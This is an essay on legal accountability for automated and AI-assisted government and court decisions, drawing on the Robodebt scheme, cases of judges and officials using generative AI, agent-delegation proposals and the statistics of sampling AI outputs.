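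In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled Social Services officials while they were preparing the 2015 Cabinet proposal. Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, had intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman during its 2017 investigation of the scheme. The commission cleared the other four, including Morrison and Kathryn Campbell, who had run Human Services when the scheme began.

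The inquiry didn't refer Withnell or Wilson for prosecution because there wasn't enough admissible evidence to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt. Key admissions they made to the investigators can't be used in a criminal trial. Investigators who can compel people to answer learn more about what happened, but some of what they learn can't help to convict anyone.

### What these consequences depended on

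None of these consequences seems to have followed from section 6A. The findings of corruption were about misleading other officials, and neither Withnell nor Wilson was the Secretary to whom the law attributed the debts. The claim for misfeasance named four officials from Human Services, including its head, and one deputy secretary from Social Services. It did not name the head of Social Services, whom section 6A treats as the decision-maker. Campbell headed both departments at different times, so the difference is more between roles than between people, but it shows what the claimants thought they had to prove.

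A deeming clause might have established the unlawful act by treating each notice as the Secretary's, but it couldn't have proved that the Secretary knew the notices were unlawful or didn't care whether they were. The claimants needed emails, minutes and legal advice to prove that.

They didn't need the clause to get money from the government either. Employers, including the government, are generally liable for wrongs that their employees commit in the course of their work. The Federal Court of Australia also thought the officials' acts could count as the government's own under ordinary principles of agency. Justice Beach wrote that, however hard it was to prove misfeasance against individuals, making the government liable for it would have been "smooth sailing". The case settled, so no court ruled on whether any of the five had committed misfeasance.

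### Blame that spreads and blame that lands too low

Accountability can fail because too many people share responsibility. In Robodebt, lawyers in one department gave a warning, officials in another wrote a proposal that left it out, a minister didn't ask why, and Cabinet approved what it was shown, so each could blame someone else. According to Canberra Daily's *Revealed* (2026), the anti-corruption commission blamed shortcomings in the departments for Morrison's failure to notice that the advice was misleading. The Australian Government, by then under a different party, said in its response to the royal commission that ministers of the former government bore "ultimate responsibility".

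Those statements are compatible, since a minister can fail in his duties without being corrupt. But together they mean that the person ultimately responsible faces no penalty. Felicity de Somerville, a former nurse, told reporters that the outcome was "grossly disappointing but not surprising". In 2017 the scheme took $11,500 from her bank account without warning, even though she had agreed to a payment plan.

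The opposite failure is to blame whoever was closest to the machine. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that a human operator similarly absorbs the blame for an accident, which protects the reputation of the technology and its builders. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Investigators faulted the operators, who had been misled by a light in the control room. The light showed that a valve had been sent a signal to close, but the valve was stuck open.

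The formal investigations into Robodebt didn't blame the staff who answered the telephones. The misconduct and corruption findings mostly concerned people senior enough to shape the scheme or defend it. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) treated frontline staff as people managers should have listened to, and recommended consulting them during program design and responding to their feedback.

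Automation had also removed the clerk who might otherwise have been blamed. Much of the clerk's work fell to the person receiving the benefit, who had to find old payslips, enter the figures online and correct the government's mistake. If Moran didn't manage this, she was left with a debt and the suggestion that she had cheated. Elish's idea is about operators, so applying it to people like Moran stretches it, but they were the humans nearest to the system and had no control over how it worked.

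Of these two failures, a clause like section 6A probably makes the spreading of blame more likely. It moves legal responsibility from clerks to the person in charge of a very large organisation, which is fairer to the clerks. But that person can truthfully say they never saw the case, and the clause attaches no personal penalty.

Requiring a clerk to approve each output risks shifting blame to the clerk, as Ben Green argued about human oversight. If a clerk had approved Moran's debt, an investigator could have asked why the clerk didn't notice that she had been out of work, even if the clerk had no payslips and no permission to reject the average.

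### Did a reviewable decision help?

Defenders of deeming clauses can reply that attributing a computer's output to an official is meant to give people a decision to challenge and someone to bring the challenge against, not to punish anyone. They can point to the victims of Robodebt, who did eventually win.

This argument has some merit. A debt notice is a decision under the social security law, so Moran could have sought a review of hers, and the tribunal repeatedly rejected averaging when people did. Section 6A removed any doubt about whether a decision existed when the program sent the notice. The tribunal's rulings later helped to show that the government had kept using averaging after learning that it was unsound.

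Even without section 6A, though, the government probably wouldn't have denied making these decisions. Human Services wanted people to pay, unlike the tax office, which wanted to avoid being bound by its letter to Joseph Pintarich. Under the Act, a debt becomes due 28 days after the Secretary gives notice of it, so arguing that nobody had made a decision would have undermined its demand for payment.

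Review also did little to stop the scheme. Carney calculates that only one in every 2,000 Robodebt debts reached the tribunal, or about 400 of the 794,000 in his count, which is broader than the court's. People first had to go through an internal review, and many had no reason to suspect that the calculation was unlawful. A successful application removed only that applicant's debt, and the department kept sending out thousands more. When the department lost, it avoided appealing to the next level, where the hearing and the decision would have been public.

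The larger victories, Amato and the class action, came from suing the Commonwealth of Australia, the legal name for the national government. The class action's claims were about money wrongly taken and harm wrongly caused, and neither depends on treating a program's output as the Secretary's decision. The plaintiffs needed a defendant, but existing law already let them sue the Commonwealth, which was the defendant that paid.

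Matthew Chaplin's case had the Secretary as the named opponent. Chaplin received a debt notice for $911.98 in October 2019, which a tribunal later reduced to $806.16. In June 2026, the High Court of Australia decided that the Secretary was right about how to count his wages. This was a kind of accountability, since the Secretary had to defend the calculation before the country's highest court. But settling one debt took nearly seven years, and Chaplin had lawyers from Victoria Legal Aid.

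### What the royal commission asked for

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme made two recommendations specifically about automation. It first recommended a consistent legal framework, with a clear way to seek review, plain explanations on departments' websites, and business rules and algorithms open to independent experts. It also recommended a body with power to monitor and audit automated systems, including whether they are fair. In neither recommendation did it ask for an official's name on each decision.

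An expert who could read Robodebt's rules would have found the averaging quickly, without waiting for Moran to appeal. The commission's other proposals would also have made the 2014 warning harder to overlook. They would require any proposal to Cabinet to state whether it needed a change in the law and to include any legal advice on that question.

The government still hasn't legislated the automation framework, but other reforms have progressed further. Carney points out that departments can no longer hide important tribunal rulings, and that officials now have a legal duty to help the Ombudsman, whom Wilson had misled.

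The new tribunal's leaders must also refer systemic problems to ministers and department heads, and annual reports must disclose the responses. Carney objects that the tribunal can notice a pattern only if enough people appeal. Robodebt produced about 400 appeals in more than four years, and the department knew about all of them.

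## What a named official can answer for when generative AI does the work

Generative AI, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, has no written rule that an expert could read and find wrong, as Robodebt did. It produces text from patterns learned from other text, and may give different answers to the same question. Agencies can use it for work that older programs left to people, such as summarising a file, assessing an argument and writing the reasons for a decision.

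Suppose the clerk handling the fictional Joan Pike's claim for a hardship payment asks a language model to draft a refusal. It produces four polite paragraphs that mention the flood, her $6,200 and the builder's invoice, and conclude that she could pay the builder in instalments. If the clerk asks for an approval instead, the model writes an equally good letter explaining that the money isn't really hers to spend. Either letter might satisfy a court, because the clerk has discretion and could lawfully decide either way.

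Courts rely largely on written reasons to infer that an official thought about a case. Those reasons were never perfect evidence, but somebody usually had to read about a person to write reasons that fitted that person's case. A clerk can now use a language model to produce such reasons even when nobody has considered the case and reached the conclusion they support.

Australian agencies may not need parliament's permission to use generative AI this way. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel classes computer-generated summaries and preliminary assessments as automated decision-making, but it requires express authority only for systems that make the decision themselves. A department can therefore say that a clerk made the decision when a model wrote everything and the clerk signed it.

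### Ready to copy and paste

In June 2025 a judge in Esquel, in southern Argentina, convicted a man of robbery and sentenced him to two and a half years in prison. The main evidence was footage from nearby security cameras and an expert's comparison of that footage with photographs of the accused, and the defence had challenged both. A line just above the part of the judgment that rejected these challenges translates as "Here is point IV re-edited, without citations and ready to copy and paste".

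The appeal judges noticed the line themselves. In *Provincia del Chubut c/ P.R.A* (2025), the Cámara en lo Penal de Esquel annulled the conviction and ordered a new trial. Judge Carina Estefanía, who gave the first opinion, pointed out that nobody knew what the trial judge had asked the chatbot to do. He might have asked it to tidy up his own paragraphs or to decide the challenges for him, and the finished text could look the same either way. She thought he had probably delegated the decision, and that at the very least he had signed the text without reading it properly. She added that the court would never have discovered the chatbot's part without that line.

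The province's highest court, the Superior Tribunal de Justicia del Chubut, reversed this ruling in March 2026 in *Provincia del Chubut c/ PAYALEF, Raúl Amelio s/ recurso de queja*. It held that courts review the reasons a judge gives, not how the judge arrived at them. Deliberation is secret, so a judge doesn't have to list the tools that helped. The province's guidelines require real human control over AI, but a breach doesn't invalidate a judgment unless it substantially affects a constitutional guarantee or causes someone concrete harm. The court said the appeal court should have accepted that the reasons belonged to the trial judge, who answers for everything he signs.

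This is close to a deeming clause for reasoning. A new appeal panel must still hear the man's arguments about the evidence and can reject the AI's paragraphs if they are wrong, so it is less harsh than it sounds. But the requirement of human control becomes very hard to enforce, because the best evidence of a breach is in the judge's chat history.

Another Argentine court did annul a ruling that relied on citations nobody could verify. According to Marval's *Ruling Annulled due to Unverified Citations Using AI*, the citations were essential to the ruling's reasoning. Together, the two outcomes give judges an odd incentive, because a judge who lets a chatbot decide a case and then checks its citations may be less likely to have the ruling annulled than one who thinks hard about the case but uses the chatbot's citations unchecked.

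Disciplining the judge is a more direct way to enforce a duty of supervision. In May 2026 Spain's judicial council opened proceedings against a judge who had used ChatGPT to draft a judgment and forgotten to delete his questions from it, as apd.cat's *The CGPJ opens proceedings against a judge who used ChatGPT* (2026) reports. But leftover text exposed him, as it did the judge in Esquel, and a judge who deleted it would probably have escaped notice.

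### A judge who said what he had done

In the First-tier Tribunal case *VP Evans & Ors v The Commissioners for HMRC* (2025), the British tax judge Christopher McNall had to decide which documents the tax authority should hand over in a dispute worth about £15 million. At the end of his decision, he volunteered that he had used AI, mainly to summarise the documents. The tool was a private version of Microsoft's Copilot Chat that the judiciary provides. He said he had treated the summaries as a first draft and satisfied himself that they were accurate, and that he had not used AI for legal research.

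He thought the case suited this approach because everything was on paper and he didn't have to judge anyone's honesty. He called himself "the decision-maker", accepted responsibility for the material, and said the judgment applied to it was "entirely mine".

The official's statement covers whose act the decision was, who thought about it and who answers for it. A deeming clause, which treats a computer's output as an official's decision, tends to merge these questions. The decision itself also gives some reason to believe him, because neither side would compromise on the broadest requests and he devised a narrower order of his own. This doesn't prove his account, since a language model can also suggest a compromise.

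The summaries are the weak point, because a summary can be accurate in every sentence and still omit the fact that would have changed the reader's mind. McNall could guard against this by reading the originals, and he listed the five sets of submissions he had considered. A clerk with sixty files waiting would find that much harder. The barrister Brendan McGurk described the decision as otherwise unremarkable (McGurk (2025), in *Use of AI in the Tribunal*), and a modest, well-documented dispute is probably the easiest kind in which to use AI honestly.

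A judge's name on an order gives less assurance that the order is correct if the judge hasn't checked the text. In 2025 two American federal judges, Henry Wingate and Julien Neals, admitted that their staff had used AI to draft faulty orders. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use* lists misquoted state law, references to people unconnected to the case, and fake quotations attributed to defendants. ABA Journal's *2 federal judges reveal AI use by staff members* says Wingate's clerk used Perplexity, an AI tool, to compile information from the court file. Reuters (2025) reported that Neals blamed "human error" for the release of his draft.

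Both judges withdrew the orders, explained what had happened and changed how they review drafts. This is real accountability, and it came much faster than anything in Robodebt, but it depended on litigants who knew the case well enough to spot the errors. The judges said the drafts had skipped the usual review, and having their names on the orders did not make up for that.

### The immunologist who built control panels

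Kémy Adé is a French health scientist with a doctorate in the immunology of ageing. Powell (2026) writes that Canada's immigration department refused her permanent residence in February 2026 because her job duties didn't match its requirements. The duties it described included "wiring and assembling control circuits" and building robot panels, according to a Toronto Star report quoted in Slashdot's *Canada's Immigration Rejected Applicant Based On AI-Invented Job Duties*. The department disclosed that generative AI had helped process her application. It said that an officer had verified all the generated content, and that AI had neither made nor recommended the decision.

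Her lawyer believes the AI invented the job. If so, either no officer compared the description with her file, or one did and missed an obvious mismatch. The rest of the disclaimer could still be true, because an officer may have personally decided to refuse her on the basis of the false description, as someone who builds control panels. A summary of the facts can determine much of the result even if it contains no recommendation.

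The department says officers may not use generative AI when deciding an application, according to New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa*. Whether that rules out using an AI summary depends on when deciding begins. In the same article, the immigration lawyer Zeynab Ziaie Moayyed cites internal figures suggesting officers spend under two minutes on each temporary residence application. Adé's application was of a different kind, but an officer with two minutes would have little time to check a summary against the documents.

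IRCC now sends some applicants the officer's notes with the refusal letter (*Explaining application refusals*, 2025). This helps catch invented facts, because applicants know their own jobs. It helps less if the facts are right but nobody weighed them.

False statements in a decision don't prove that AI was involved. In *Horvath*, decided in November 2026, a Canadian refugee tribunal had quoted a nonexistent Federal Court ruling when it removed a man's refugee status. The tribunal had to decide whether criminal harassment was a serious crime, and according to the quotation, courts had consistently treated it as one. Mach (2026), in *Adjudicator relied on ‘phantom’ citation to remove refugee status*, reports that the man's own lawyer suspects carelessness, not AI, and that the tribunal's members have been told not to use AI for their decisions. An audit also found dozens of inaccurate citations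 in the Federal Court's own rulings (Mach (2026), in *Organization’s audit of Federal Court decisions finds dozens of inaccurate citations*).

The judge in *Horvath* sent the case back without establishing where the quotation came from. So a court can correct false reasons without knowing who or what wrote them, but it has no similar way to catch accurate, relevant reasons that don't reflect anyone's thinking.

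People who suspect that officials used AI may have to go to a tribunal to find out. In Britain, a Mr Elsbury noticed that HMRC's letters rejecting claims for research tax credits had suspiciously uniform wording. In December 2023 he asked whether AI was involved, and HMRC would neither confirm nor deny it. A tribunal ordered it to answer in 2025 (Craggs, 2025, *Tribunal orders HMRC to disclose whether it used AI in R&D claims*). Better models can easily vary their wording, which would remove this clue.

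### Delegating to something that can't be punished

When a department head delegates a power to an official, some responsibility goes with it. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) argues that this doesn't happen with AI, because starting a system is closer to switching on a machine than to delegating. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) argues that people take care partly because they know their actions can affect their own future, whereas the consequences of an AI system's mistake fall on the people around it. A department can replace a model after a mistake, but it can't use the prospect of a Senate hearing to make the model more careful.

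This matters more with AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps and can pass parts of the work to other agents. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) proposes in detail how to keep such work under control. The three Google DeepMind researchers wrote mainly with commercial markets in mind, but much of their framework could apply to a benefits office.

| | What the proposal requires | What it could mean for Pike's claim |
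|---|---|---|
| Authority | Access only to what the task needs, less at each further hand-off, and human approval where the stakes are high | The agent may read her file and draft a letter, but not send a refusal |
| Responsibility | Clear roles and a permanent record of who delegated what to whom | The department can identify who chose the agent and who decided the claim |
| Monitoring | Checks on the process as well as the result when a task is long or critical | The department keeps the agent's instructions, sources and drafts |
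| Revocation | Automatic loss of access when an agent's behaviour looks suspicious or its record worsens | The department can stop the agent's work the same day |

*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) proposes giving each agent a digital credential that identifies the person responsible for it, expires on a set date and can be cancelled earlier. The credential resembles the document a department head uses to delegate a power. It would show who was responsible for the agent that refused Pike, but not whether that person was paying attention.

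The most demanding requirement in the DeepMind proposal is that people should delegate only work whose results someone can verify. If a task is too subjective to check, they should break it into smaller parts until each part is checkable. In Pike's case, someone can check her bank balance, the date of the flood and whether the invoice is genuine, but not whether a person who owes all her savings should count as having any. Dividing that question further wouldn't make it objective, so a person should decide it. The result is close to Germany's rule that a machine may decide only where there is no discretion.

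The rules for long chains of agents transfer less well to government. They would require an agent, at set points, either to accept liability for everything further down the chain or to stop and ask the human for fresh authority. In a market, a deposit or a contract can back up the promise to pay. A software supplier's deposit might compensate the department, but Pike needs someone with legal power to decide her claim. Only stopping to ask makes sense for a government agency.

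Tomašev and colleagues also warn against adding people to a chain merely to absorb blame, the "moral crumple zone" that Elish described. They want systems to require more human attention when a case is uncertain, but recognise that people who receive too many requests start approving them automatically. They say it is crucial to establish how many agents one person can reliably oversee, but don't give a number. Their framework is a proposal, so nobody yet knows whether it would make officials better supervisors.

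### Four hundredths of a second

The length of a working day limits how many claims an official can check. Australia's disability insurance agency receives roughly 660,000 claims a day. If a language model assessed them all and one official had to answer for the results, that official would have about 0.04 seconds per claim in an eight-hour day. At five minutes per claim, the official could read 96 a day.

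The official would have to rely on samples. Suppose staff carefully check 3,000 randomly chosen outputs and find no errors. If one output in 1,000 were wrong, the chance of finding no errors in the sample would be 0.999^3000, or about 5 per cent. The official could therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the error rate is below 0.1 per cent. When a sample contains no errors, dividing three by the number of outputs checked gives the approximate upper limit on the error rate at that confidence level.

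| Outputs checked, no errors found | Error rate supported at 95% confidence | Wrong outputs a day at that rate | Time to check at five minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | Below about 1% | 6,600 | 25 hours |
| 3,000 | Below about 0.1% | 660 | 250 hours |
| 30,000 | Below about 0.01% | 66 | 2,500 hours |

Checking 3,000 outputs would take one person about six weeks, or 31 people one day. This is affordable, and the official would learn more from it than many agencies know about their human clerks. But even if all 3,000 were correct, there could still be several hundred mistakes a day. If only one of the 660,000 outputs were wrong, staff would have to check 627,000 of them to have a 95 per cent chance of finding it.

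Random sampling is also poor at finding mistakes concentrated in a small group. Suppose the model wrongly refuses 200 people every day because it misreads one bank's statements, and gets everything else right. The overall error rate is only 0.03 per cent, and a random sample of 3,000 has about a 40 per cent chance of including none of the 200. Everyone in the group could lose their payment while the department truthfully reports a clean sample. Checking more refusals and more claims of unusual types would help, but only if somebody thinks to check the right type.

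The calculation assumes that the checkers notice every error. If they catch only half, the same clean sample supports only the claim that the error rate is below 0.2 per cent, not 0.1. Fluent reasons could easily make errors harder to notice, so the agency would need to plant some wrong outputs and count how many its checkers found. It would also need to repeat this test whenever it changed the model or the model's instructions.

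It isn't even clear what the checkers should count as an error in a discretionary decision, because two careful officials could disagree about Pike without either being wrong. A sample could show how often experienced officials would have decided differently from the model, which is worth knowing but is not an error rate.

An average over all claims is a poor guide to Pike's, because few claimants have $6,200 in the bank and owe all of it to a builder. The official could truthfully tell her that the system makes few mistakes, but would have no basis in the sample for saying that anyone considered her circumstances.

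### What would make the signature honest

Putting an official's name on a decision suggests that the official had the power to make it, that someone thought about the case, and that the official can answer for it. Parliament can make the first true by passing a law, but the attribution is honest only if the other two are also true.

The wording should therefore match what the official did. A department head who approved a well-tested system can honestly sign a statement that they approved it and will have its mistakes corrected, but not a letter beginning "I have considered your circumstances". Accurate wording won't pay Pike's rent, and Adé's refusal came with a detailed disclaimer. Disclaimers do become boilerplate, but a specific claim gives a lawyer something to disprove. The Australian minister who wrongly claimed to have weighed a counsellor's letter lost in court for that reason.

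Where the law requires a judgment about a person, somebody also has to make that judgment. It is safest for the clerk to look at the original documents and record a conclusion before seeing the model's draft. For Pike, one line would be enough: "Owes all her savings to the builder, so grant." The model could then write the letter.

This asks more of clerks than courts ask of ministers, who may rely on drafts by their staff. The department might object to that difference, but a minister's staff have read the file, and if a model writes the draft, perhaps nobody has. A better objection is that people who commit early tend to defend their first view. The agency could reduce that risk by letting the clerk change the conclusion after reading the draft, and by keeping both versions. This would still take minutes per claim, so no single official could do it for 660,000 claims. If an agency can't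 find enough people to do it, it shouldn't attribute that many individual judgments to anyone.

The official also needs the power to reject an output and to stop the system. Stopping a system that pays hundreds of thousands of people could do more harm than its errors, which is a good reason not to rely on a single off switch. The department could instead stop the model from drafting refusals while letting it continue with routine approvals.

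Someone must then be able to take over the refusals. Tomašev and colleagues warn that people lose skills they no longer use, and suggest giving them some work that AI could do. This would reduce the department's savings from automation. Without that practice, the Secretary could have the legal power to stop the model but no staff who remember how to decide a hardship claim.

Finally, the agency has to keep the model's instructions, the documents it received, its drafts and any changes the official made. Chubut's highest court would object, at least for judges, that deliberation is secret. Secrecy protects judges from outside pressure, but a benefits clerk doesn't have a judge's independence. Also, a record of a program's inputs and outputs isn't a record of anyone's private thoughts.

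A more technical objection is that the records might not explain the result, because the reasoning a model writes out doesn't always match what happens inside it, as Tomašev and colleagues note. The records would still show simpler facts, such as whether the judge in Esquel asked for tidier paragraphs or for a ruling. They could also show what was in front of the officer who refused Adé, which her lawyer said he would love to see.
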